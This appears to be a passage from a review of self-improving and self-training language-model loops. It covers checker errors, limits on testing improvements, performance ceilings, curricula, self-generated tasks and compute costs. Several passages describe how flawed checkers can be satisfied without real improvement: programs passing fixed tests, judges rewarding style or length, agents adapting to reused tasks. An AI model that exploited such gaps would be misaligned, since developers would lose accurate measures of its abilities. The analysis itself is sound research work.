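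Here the reward fell, unlike in the majority-vote experiments, where it rose as accuracy fell. A flawed checker is probably not the cause, because the pass rate would have stayed high if the model had learned to pass the tests with incorrect code. According to Lin, training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model around a few brittle patterns, which displaced its broader programming skills.

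That curve comes from a single run, but shorter runs support the pattern. Lin trained for ten periods of 20 steps, starting each from the previous period's model, and repeated this with five random seeds. The seven-billion-parameter model ended at 11.8% on average and the three-billion-parameter model at 4.9%. Within each period, the larger model finished about 17 points below its highest reading. Part of that gap may be noise, because the highest of 20 noisy readings usually overstates the true level.

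Penalties for moving away from an earlier model did not prevent the collapse. Stopping at the right time helped more. When Lin restarted training from the model at step 50, it reached 81% after 20 more steps, but the model from step 150 ended at zero. With a rule that stopped each period soon after the expected peak and passed on the best model, the ten-period chain averaged 22.2% over three seeds, compared with 20.7% over five seeds for GRPO without the rule.

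The convergence theorems assume that progress carries over from one round to the next. These runs suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can violate that assumption even when the checker is a program.

### Checking the new model instead of its answers

A developer can respond to these collapses by adding a second check that keeps an updated system only if it tests better than the old one, but this check makes errors too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studied AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools without retraining the underlying model. A simple rule accepted any revision that scored higher on a set of test tasks. On average, 45.6% of the revisions it accepted were worse than what they replaced.

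Some of those mistakes came from chance, since a worse system can score better on a small sample. Others can arise because the agent adapts to earlier results on the same tasks. Gao and colleagues replaced the simple rule with a statistical test that requires stronger evidence and allows for reused tasks, which cut the share of worse revisions to 2.8%. The test accounts for chance directly, but its guarantee holds only if there is a known limit on the bias from reuse.

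Even a check free of both problems has a theoretical limit. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that if the candidates can be any computer programs, no test that always finishes can accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. Now take any test that always ends in "accept" or "reject", and write a candidate that runs this test on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

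- If the test accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the test has accepted a program that is no improvement.
- If the test rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the test has rejected a real improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Randomizing the test does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the test secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but it still exists.

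Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide a nontrivial question about behaviour for every program. A test can meet either half of the guarantee alone. For example, a test that requires a formal proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

The full guarantee holds again for a narrower score if both time and the number of candidates are limited. Suppose there are finitely many candidates and the score counts only what a program outputs within T steps. The test can then run each candidate for T steps and pick one that scores higher. The trick in the proof fails here because a candidate that ran the whole test inside itself would need more than T steps and would score 0.

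A time limit can let a program get gradually worse even if the test is right about the measured score every time. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but always too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. An update makes it fast on one task but makes it fail another altogether. The test accepts the update because the measured score rises to 1, although the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5.

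The impossibility proof relies on a candidate built around the test, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce by accident. But the decline requires only a measure that leaves out something the developer cares about. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. Their theorems are about the worst case and don't predict how often real systems decline this way.

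### Which domains have a good enough checker

The four main kinds of checker differ in what their approval establishes and in the systematic errors they leave.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | Main systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof follows from the axioms | The formal statement may not express what the developer meant |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | A program that fails on other inputs can pass |
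| Learned judge | The output resembles work that earlier raters approved | Style or length can earn credit that the content doesn't deserve |
| Self-assessment | The model approves of its own answer | The check shares the model's mistakes |

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank checkers from formal verifiers, the strongest, to self-assessment, the weakest, and find that loops with stronger checkers have produced larger improvements. Experiments by Song and colleagues show the weakness of self-assessment. When they asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

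Errors in unit testing can be random or systematic. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 20 randomly chosen tests 82% of the time, and passes 500 less than 1% of the time. If each check uses fresh random inputs, a correct program always has the higher pass rate, so repeated rounds favour it. If the tests never change, a program that handles only those inputs scores as well as a correct one, and more samples make the loop more likely to find such a program.

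The theorems about reaching any target therefore apply most directly to board games, formal mathematics and calculations with known answers, where the checker's score can be the target. Even there, the other assumptions about the model and its training must hold. In programming, the theorems apply as far as the tests capture what the program should do. Looking up the answer is an excellent check for factual questions, but the model's own opinion adds almost nothing.

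Essays, advice and research plans have no exact checker. A developer can train a judge on human ratings and run the same loop with a growing budget, but the theorems then guarantee only that the learner will produce the outputs the judge rates highest.

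## Can the target keep moving upward?

If a model's score on a fixed test rises in every round, its gains must shrink towards zero, even with a perfect checker and however many samples it draws, because the score can't exceed 100%. A model that starts at 30% can gain at most 70 percentage points in total, so at most 70 rounds can bring a gain of a full point or more, and at most 700 can bring a tenth of a point or more.

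This argument doesn't determine when the slowdown begins or where the score ends up. The model could gain one point a round for 70 rounds and reach 100%. It could also gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, and never get past 50%.

The slowdown also depends on how we measure progress. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. Its accuracy rises by 9 points and then by only 0.9, but its errors become ten times rarer each time. A score that counted these tenfold reductions would have no upper limit, but a model with a very high score might still fail at anything harder than the test. An open-ended target needs tasks that can keep getting harder, such as addition, where the numbers can always be made longer even though accuracy at any one length can't exceed 100%.

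### Fixed and growing ceilings

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, apply the same argument to coding agents, which are language models that draft, test and revise programs in a loop. If round t raises the expected quality of the program by at least η_t, and quality can never exceed B, then

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 + … ≤ B − starting quality

and the gains shrink to zero. If every gain instead stays above some fixed amount c, quality rises by at least cT over T rounds and eventually passes any limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that an agent levels off if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed, and can escape only if that set grows. Growth alone isn't enough, because the set could grow in every round while the gains halve.

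Both conclusions follow almost immediately from their premises. The case of endless growth drops the assumption that quality has a maximum. A fixed list of possible edits is also not a limit in itself, because an agent that can only add or delete one character at a time can still write any program, given enough steps.

The paper's practical point is about agents whose model no longer changes. Such an agent can still rewrite its scaffold, meaning the tools, tests and prompts around the model. It might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check changes it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a frozen model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. A self-training loop changes the model, so the ceiling can rise further, up to the attainable optimum r* of the model class.

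Using several agents doesn't raise the ceiling if the developer picks the best answer, because the group can do no better than its best member. A group that votes can do better than its best member, unless most of the agents fail on the same tasks. In a test of 30 agents from one model family on 55 programming tasks, most of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks.

Real coding agents seem to level off. Across 401 development sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools show the same pattern, so we can't tell from the decline whether a fixed set of reachable changes caused it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, a better experiment that would keep the model fixed and add new tools one at a time.

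### A proof of unbounded growth

Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, claims to prove that an AI agent can grow without bound once it feeds its own outputs back as inputs. In this Noise-to-Meaning model, the agent has a context C, which is its stored memory. At each step, it combines random noise with the context to produce an output m, then writes m into the context. The proof rests on two premises about the size of the context:

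- Once the size exceeds a threshold Γ, every output carries more than Γ units of information.
- Each update increases the size by at least δ times the information in the output, where δ is a positive constant.

Once the context has passed the threshold, k more steps therefore increase its size by at least kδΓ, which grows without limit as k increases. This conclusion is almost the same as the second premise. A diary likewise grows without limit if its owner adds at least one page a day and never removes any.

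Neither the size of a context nor the information in an output, as Ando defines it, measures skill. The simplest version of Ando's definition counts the bits that a compression program saves on the output. By that measure, a string of a million zeros scores nearly a million bits because it compresses to almost nothing, while a short, dense proof that barely compresses scores very low.

Ando also proves that the loop never settles into a fixed state while its noise stays random, because each step overwrites part of the context with something that depends on the noise. But the loop could keep changing without improving, as the results of repeated coin tosses do.

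As a test, Ando had Llama-3-8B read its own output ten times in a row. With random sampling, the text grew by about 22 tokens each time and reached 218. When the model always chose the most likely token, the text stopped growing at nine tokens. The test counted tokens and didn't measure performance on any task. A short program in an appendix is meant to confirm the theorem numerically, but as printed it can't, because the number it tracks is always 0 or 1 and never reaches the threshold of 10.

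Real language models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Ando shows that under such a limit the context repeatedly fills up and loses its oldest part, so the theorem describes an agent with unlimited memory.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue more philosophically that performance levels off under any fixed purpose, so an open-ended system must create new purposes and concepts. They offer this as a design principle and don't show that a working system can do it.

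### What self-revision cannot change

Lu (2026) shows in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that one kind of limit on an agent's original code still applies after the agent rewrites that code. A decision task is a yes-or-no question about every whole number, such as whether it is prime. A task belongs to the agent's computability class if some program with access to the same outside sources as the agent would answer every case correctly in finite time.

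Lu proves that self-revision never takes an agent outside this class. A single program can simulate the agent's whole state, including its solver, its training data and the code that makes the improvements, and can carry out each rewrite. That program could decide from the start anything the revised agent can decide. So the agent can never learn to decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. This limit is closely related to the undecidability of testing improvements.

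This still allows almost every practical gain, because the class has no limit on time or memory. A program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible game, so an untrained chess program and a perfect one belong to the same class. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps working out answers and storing them in a table. It can answer more and more questions quickly, but it stays in its class. Lu says explicitly that the theory sets no upper bound on practical improvement.

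An agent may lack the information to find a program that solves its task, even if one exists. Suppose a teacher has chosen one of 4,096 rules. Each rule has a simple program, so all of them are in the agent's computability class from the start. But an agent that learns only from the teacher's yes-or-no answers needs at least 12 answers in the worst case, because 11 can distinguish at most 2,048 rules. The agent can't reduce that number by rewriting its method for choosing questions. When an agent lacks information, this limit is much tighter than the one set by its computability class.

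Self-revision can also weaken an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that can change the family of models they choose from. In their main example, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different points, even random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the rule will work on an eleventh. If the agent raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it can end up fitting every data set perfectly without learning anything.

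The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues call a family learnable if some number of examples is enough to get close to its best model, whatever distribution the data come from. They prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the combined set of models the agent could reach has a bounded VC dimension. As a safeguard, they suggest accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the family's flexibility under a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

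This result restricts how fast flexibility may grow relative to the data, but doesn't limit skill. An agent that collects more examples can use a higher cap. The theorem also covers the worst possible distribution, but large neural networks that could memorise random labels often do well on new data. A self-training loop that keeps the same network meets the condition, because a network with finitely many possible settings has a bounded VC dimension. The condition matters if the developer raises r* by using ever larger models, since each may require more examples.

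### Easy-to-hard training

None of these results explains how a model gets from tasks it can do to tasks it can't yet do. One way to get there is to make the training tasks harder as the model improves. Liu and colleagues analyse this in a setting with as many training rounds as difficulty levels. The easy-to-hard curriculum starts with questions from the easiest level and moves up one level each round. The alternative uses the same number of questions per round but always draws them from an equal mixture of all levels. Both are finally tested on this mixture.

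Their Theorem 5.2 extends the single-task feedback formula and gives conditions under which the curriculum has the higher guaranteed score. The starting model must be neither too weak nor too strong, and each round needs enough questions. The steps in difficulty must also stay within known limits. For every model that training might produce, the accuracy on level i divided by the accuracy on level i + 1 must lie between

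((i + 1)/i)^β′ and ((i + 1)/i)^β

where β′ and β are positive constants and β′ is the smaller one. With β′ = 0.25, a model must be at least 1.19 times as accurate on the first level as on the second.

Suppose there are three levels, with β′ = 0.25, β = 0.29 and a starting score of 0.30 on the mixture. The sample budget is the same as in the earlier worked case, where F(x) = 0.95 − 0.2/√x. Three rounds on the mixture guarantee a score of at least 0.71. The curriculum starts on easier questions, where the model scores at least 0.35, so the first round retains more correct answers. It guarantees at least 0.61 on the first level after one round, 0.67 on the second after two, and 0.69 on the third after three. A model that scores 0.69 on the hardest level does better on the others, which gives at least 0.79 on the mixture. These numbers come from the theorem's formulas and aren't in the paper.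 All the guarantees are lower bounds, so training on the mixture could still do better in practice.

Moderate steps in difficulty work best. If the levels are almost equally hard, the curriculum barely differs from the mixture. With β′ = 0.02 and β = 0.06, the curriculum's guarantee in the same example is 0.712, compared with 0.709 for the mixture. If the steps are too large, a model that has learned one level rarely succeeds on the next. At a success rate of 1%, 2,000 questions yield only about 20 correct answers to train on.

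The condition on difficulty steps requires the accuracy ratios to stay above 1 even after training. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, this limits accuracy on the harder levels. With β′ = 0.25, the model must be at least 1.32 times as accurate on the first level as on the third, so it can never get more than 76% of the third level right. If the number of questions in the worked example increases without limit, the guaranteed score on the mixture rises to 108%, so the assumptions can't all hold when the budget is large. The theorem can describe early progress through the levels, but not a model that masters one level after another.

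Liu and colleagues measured the required number of questions on their artificial shortest-path task, using Llama-3.2-1B at starting accuracies of 35% to 55%. The curriculum usually began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. The theory predicts that such a threshold exists, but this range comes from one small model on one task. The curriculum's lead was usually largest when β′ was between 0.2 and 0.5.

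They also trained Qwen3-8B on ten kinds of exercise from DeepMind Mathematics, which has ready-made easy, medium and hard levels. A strict curriculum beat the mixture on six kinds and did worse on four, with differences ranging from +10.6 to −6.6 percentage points. On nine of the ten, the best schedule favoured one level in each round but kept some questions from the others. For one kind of addition and subtraction exercise, drawing about 87% of each round's questions from the favoured level beat the mixture by 17.1 points. But a developer would have to choose such a schedule in advance, and the best one differed between exercises. Liu and colleagues left out exercises where the levels differed too little or the schedule made almost no difference.

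### Models that write their own tasks

People wrote those three levels, but a loop meant to improve indefinitely would need an endless supply of tasks that are only slightly too hard for the current model. In some subjects, it is easy to produce endless tasks. A developer can use a computer to multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, ask a model to recover them from the product, and check the answer with a single multiplication. The primes can be as long as the developer likes. But no known method can factor such a product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, so practically every attempt would fail and the model would have nothing to learn from.

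*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent systems that let models write such tasks. Absolute Zero and R-Zero train a model to propose tasks as well as to solve them, SPICE bases its tasks on a collection of documents, and SOAR rewards the task writer when the solver measurably improves.

SWE-Growth trains a model to repair software. An injector model takes a working program and adds a bug that makes some of its tests fail. A repair must exist because undoing the change would work, and the tests can check whether an attempted repair succeeds. A student model makes four attempts at each task. A stronger teacher model, which is not updated during training, then makes four attempts at each task that the student doesn't reliably solve.

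Valid tasks were often useless for training. In a trial with 63 tasks, the student failed all four attempts on 47 and succeeded in all four on three. The reinforcement learning method in SWE-Growth learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it could learn only from the remaining 13. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. SWE-Growth trains the student on the teacher's repairs for tasks that the student always fails and the teacher solves at least half the time. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning uses the tasks it now sometimes solves. The injector earns a reward for tasks that are useful in either stage.

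Liang and colleagues then varied the number of real software issues the injector used to make its tasks. They continued training until performance on a separate set of problems stopped improving. SWE-bench Pro contains real software issues, and TerminalBench 2.1 contains command-line tasks not used in training.

| Source tasks | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
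| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

With about ten times as many source tasks, the score on SWE-bench Pro levelled off only 1.3 points higher. That is close to the typical variation of about one point between repeated evaluations in the main experiments. On TerminalBench, the largest of the three task sets gave the lowest score. More source tasks may have slightly raised the score at which software repair levelled off, but all three runs levelled off below the teacher's 38.5% on SWE-bench Pro.

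Much of the improvement also depended on the teacher. In the main comparison, which began with a warm-up on another model's solutions, SWE-Growth's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 28.5% to 31.7% over two rounds. Self-play without the teacher went from 28.2% to 29.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

The teacher didn't have to be better than the student overall. With a weaker teacher, the trained student solved 208 of 688 tasks, compared with 195 for the original student and 192 for the teacher. It solved 25 tasks that both had missed, though some of those may be luck, since results vary between runs. But a student that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to outperform the teacher, so the results suggest that a loop can combine the strengths of two models.

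### Strong play and perfect play

In board games, self-play makes the task harder automatically, because the opponent improves along with the player. This doesn't guarantee progress towards perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always switches to the move that beats its previous version will win every match against that version, but it will keep cycling through the same three moves.

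Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on two games that have exact solvers, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

The standard version learned to play well but not perfectly. In 60 recorded games of Connect Four, it chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every game, usually within the first few moves. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of these mistakes may not have given up a win. But in the game that Kong and colleagues show in detail, the program repeatedly gave up winning positions.

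On square Chomp boards, the first player can always win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirroring the opponent's moves. The program played these boards perfectly in the recorded games. Mirroring no longer works on 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, and the program played none of 60 games perfectly on either. Self-play can reinforce such errors, because the program learns from searches that rely on its own mistaken evaluations of positions.

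Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training signal while keeping the same self-play and search.

| Game | Perfect games, self-play only | Perfect games, with solver's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The perfect games on the 10 by 11 board show that the network could represent good enough play, so the model class didn't cause the earlier failures there. But the improved program chose a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions on that board. In Connect Four, the solver's moves delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average but never produced a perfect game. Kong and colleagues tested only the final version of each program, so longer training or deeper search might narrow the gap.

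## What a higher target costs in samples and compute

Longer training or deeper search might have brought those game programs closer to perfect play, but both cost money. According to the convergence theorems, a learner can reach any target below r*, the attainable optimum, with enough samples. Whether a developer can afford them depends on the price of a sample and how fast the number needed grows as the target rises.

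### The bill for one loop

Suppose that generating a sample costs g, checking it costs v, and training on a retained sample costs u. The whole loop then costs

total cost = sum over rounds t of [N_t × (g + v) + n_t × u]

Generating and checking a sample uses g + v compute, even if the sample fails. With a right-or-wrong checker and a pass rate of r_t, retaining n_t samples takes about n_t/r_t attempts, so each retained sample requires (g + v)/r_t + u compute, where u is for training. If g = 1, v = 0.1 and u = 3, a retained sample requires 6.7 units at a pass rate of 30%, and nearly half of that is training. At 1%, it requires 113 units, almost all of them used by failed attempts. A result that reports only the number of retained samples therefore leaves out most of the compute used on hard tasks.

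If the number of retained samples doubles each round and each sample takes the same compute, 20 rounds take about a million times as much compute as the first round (2^20 − 1), and the last round alone accounts for half of the total. *Spend Wisely* started its Llama-3-8B experiment with 2,560 retained answers, so a 20th doubling round would have needed 1.3 billion. A better model needs fewer attempts per retained answer, but even raising the pass rate from 30% to 100% would reduce the attempts only by a factor of 3.3.

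Rare successes take many attempts even within a single round. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, that is about three million attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, the model would generate 30 billion tokens for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

### Long solutions and training in stages

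Success often becomes rare because a solution has many steps. If all L steps must be right and each is right with probability q, the solution succeeds with probability q^L. The average number of attempts per success is 1/q^L, which grows exponentially with L.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) compares this with a staged approach. Its system, Genesys, uses language-model agents to design new architectures for language models. It writes the code for a design one unit at a time, tests each unit, and keeps the ones that pass, so a later failure doesn't undo earlier work. The average number of attempts is then L/q. The table applies both formulas to steps that succeed 80% of the time.

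| Steps | Attempts at the whole solution | Attempts at single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 63 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 125 |

The staged approach needs a checker that can recognise a correct part. A checker that tests only the final answer, as in STaR, can't do that.

Even a checker that tests every step may not be enough, because a valid step can leave a goal that is impossible to prove. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained to prove theorems about mathematical optimisation in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step. In one example, the model has to show that a sum is never negative. Lean accepts a step that splits off some of the positive terms, which the model can easily prove are positive. But the sum of the remaining terms can be negative, so the proof can no longer succeed. If Lean accepts two continuations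 at every point of a 20-step proof and only one of them leads to the goal, there are about a million paths to search.

Easy-to-hard training is another way to work in stages. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and the developer wants 1,000 correct solutions to 20-step problems. Starting with those problems would take about a billion attempts. Instead, the developer could first collect 1,000 correct solutions to five-step problems, which takes 32,000 attempts. If training on them raises the accuracy per step to 80%, collecting 1,000 correct solutions to ten-step problems takes 9,300 attempts. If training on those raises the accuracy to 95%, the 20-step problems take only 2,800. The three stages need about 44,000 attempts in all.

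Training on short problems first works only if they use the same steps as long ones. It fails when a hard problem depends on an idea that appears in no easier problem, or when nobody has easier versions to train on. Accuracy per step also has to keep improving as problems get longer. At 99% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step solution still takes about 23,000 attempts on average to get right. For a 50% chance of success on L steps, the error rate per step must be no more than about 0.69/L, so a solution ten times as long requires one-tenth the error rate.

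### The relative budget of an attempt

Developers also choose how long each attempt may run. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, relate that choice to the number of samples a loop needs. They define the relative budget as

ξ = H / E[T]

where H is the maximum number of tokens per attempt and E[T] is the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. If the model needs 2,000 tokens on average and the limit is 1,000, ξ is 0.5.

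In their setup, an attempt earns more reward the earlier it reaches the solution and nothing if it runs out of tokens. The table shows how many samples are enough to guarantee improvement in one round and how large that improvement can be, omitting constants and logarithms. Here κ measures how far one update may move the model from its current behaviour, and f(ξ) describes how likely the model is to finish within the token limit when ξ is small.

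| Regime | Relative budget | Samples per round | Improvement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | Far below 1 | 1 / (√κ × f(ξ)^(3/2)) | H × √(κ × f(ξ)) |
| Balanced | Around 1 | 1 / √κ | H × √κ |
| Ample | Far above 1 | ξ / √κ | H × √κ / ξ |

In the deficient regime, the model almost never finishes in time, so the required number of samples rises steeply. Suppose a solution needs three insights that arrive at random, at a steady rate per token. Halving a small relative budget then cuts the chance of success to about an eighth and, for the same κ, multiplies the required number of samples by about 23.

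In the ample regime, nearly every attempt succeeds and the model has little left to learn. Updates must usually become smaller as ξ grows, so the number of samples per round grows as ξ² and the improvement shrinks as 1/ξ². Raising the token limit also increases the compute per sample, so training takes the least compute in the balanced regime.

Wachi and colleagues then analyze the loop over many rounds, again assuming that insights arrive at random. They prove that ξ can grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds, while the gap between the average reward and its maximum shrinks as 1/ξ. Halving the gap this way takes twice as many rounds and, by the end, four times as many samples per round, so the total number of samples rises about eightfold.

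The maximum here would mean solving every problem instantly. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that such unlimited progress may look unrealistic, and that their continuous model may fit badly when solutions become very short. The theory also covers only problems with a finite average solution time. If a model sometimes stops at a wrong answer, its average solution time on that problem is infinite, however often it succeeds otherwise. The relative budget therefore describes unfinished attempts better than incorrect ones.

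Their experiments support the part about token limits. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics with different limits and a fixed number of training steps. Accuracy was negligible when ξ was far below 1, rose sharply near 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. Part of the jump may occur simply because a low limit can cut off an answer before the model finishes it, whatever the model has learned.

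### Measured curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. In over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they fitted the pass rate on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

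Under the formula, if B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times. If B is 2, these fall to three and ten times. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as C^(−B). In the Gaussian model, making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times the samples, which corresponds to B = 1. The worst-case guarantee for exponential budgets allows for a hundred times as much computation for the same reduction, which corresponds to B = 1/2.

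In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Their training method, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, higher than the ceilings of the established methods they tested.

Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised that ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems, so the ceiling is not r*. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of compute would have reached 0.61 at the lower precision. The order of the problems mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

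Larger batches of samples also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. This fits the theorem that a loop with a fixed number of samples per round stays a certain distance below its optimum, although reinforcement learning on a language model doesn't meet that theorem's assumptions.

The S-shaped formula always levels off, so a good fit can't prove that a ceiling exists beyond the measured range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare it with a formula that has no ceiling, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. They found that how well the fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

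The two shapes are hard to tell apart if a run stops at three times C_mid. With B = 1, the S-curve has by then reached 75% of its possible gain, while a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint has reached 77%. At ten times C_mid, the S-curve is at 91% and the line is at 108%, which is impossible.

Khatri and colleagues also used the extra compute to make more passes through the same set of about 52,000 training questions, so the levelling off could partly reflect a limited supply of questions. New and harder questions might have changed the curve.

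Gains also shrink from round to round in other loops. In *OptProver*, the model searches for proofs, trains on those that Lean accepts and repeats. Two rounds raised its success rate on 400 optimisation problems from 13.25% to 28.75% with the smallest search budget, and from 32% to 50% with 32 times that budget. Each round added less than the one before. Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to hard problems with long proofs. This fits the cost equation, since the same number of attempts yields fewer new proofs when only hard problems remain.

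Genesys showed a similar slowdown, although its agents searched for better designs without retraining themselves. The average benchmark score of its designs rose by 4.1 points over the first 300 designs, 5.9 over the first 500 and 7.1 over the first 1,000. Each hundred designs therefore added about 1.4 points over the first 300, about 0.9 over the next 200 and about 0.25 over the last 500.

### Larger models

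All these curves and the convergence theorems are for a model of fixed size. A larger model uses more compute per attempt but may succeed more often. If it uses five times as much and raises the pass rate from 1% to 10%, the compute per correct answer falls by half.

Khatri and colleagues also trained a much larger model, which matched and then passed the eight-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). That comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pre-train the larger model. Still, once a small model is close to its ceiling, moving to a larger one can take less compute than drawing more samples.

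### Samples that repeat one another

The theorems assume that every retained sample is an independent draw, but real loops usually collect many answers to the same questions, and those answers resemble one another. If the answers to one question have a correlation of 0.2, then k of them are as useful for estimating an average over all questions as k/(1 + 0.2(k − 1)) answers to separate questions. Sixteen answers to one question are equivalent to 4 answers to separate questions, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 5.

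To measure this similarity, Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 240 questions, both before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had a language model group the answers by solution strategy. The original model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's answers used three strategies, while the trained model's 16 answers all used the same one. The exact counts depend on how finely the grouping separates strategies, but both models clearly used far fewer than 16 strategies per question on average.

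In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may have been new or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

When a problem has many valid answers, a developer can count how many distinct ones a model finds. *Generating Special Triangulations with Transformers* (Arnal, Yip and colleagues, 2026) does this for triangulations, which divide a geometric shape into triangle-like pieces. The researchers had a network propose triangulations of a kind used in string theory, checked them exactly with software, and added the valid ones to the training data, repeating this loop until performance stopped improving. Starting from at most five known triangulations per shape, the loop found up to 229% more distinct triangulations than a model trained on the starting data alone. In the most complex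 cases, the loop still fell short of models trained on much larger data sets, mainly because it failed on some shapes. Arnal and colleagues suggest that some shapes need a minimum amount of starting data before the loop can work.

Even a perfect generator repeats itself. If a problem has 1,000 equally likely valid answers, the first 1,000 samples contain about 630 different ones. The next 1,000 add about 230 new ones, and the 1,000 after that add about 85.

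A new sample can also teach the model nothing. Like SWE-Growth, ScaleRL learns nothing from a question whose answers are all right or all wrong, so it drops such questions. With 16 answers and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. This is nearly 100% when p is 50%, but only 15% when p is 1% or 99%. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model masters it.

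### When checking is the expensive part

For a proof or a short program, v is usually small, but it becomes the largest item when checking requires people, an experiment or a long computation. If a person takes five minutes to judge an answer, judging a million answers takes about 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

Genesys had to train a new language model to test each design. To save compute, it tested many designs at a small size and only the best at larger ones. The plan allowed for 1,000 models with 14 million parameters, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens, and only five with 350 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so one of the largest tests took about 1,800 times as much compute as one of the smallest. The five largest together took about nine times as much as the 1,000 smallest.

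Over the first 500 designs, the average score rose by 5.9 points with these small tests and by 1.7 without them. But small tests can save money only if they predict results at larger sizes, and a design that works only at a large size would fail the first test.

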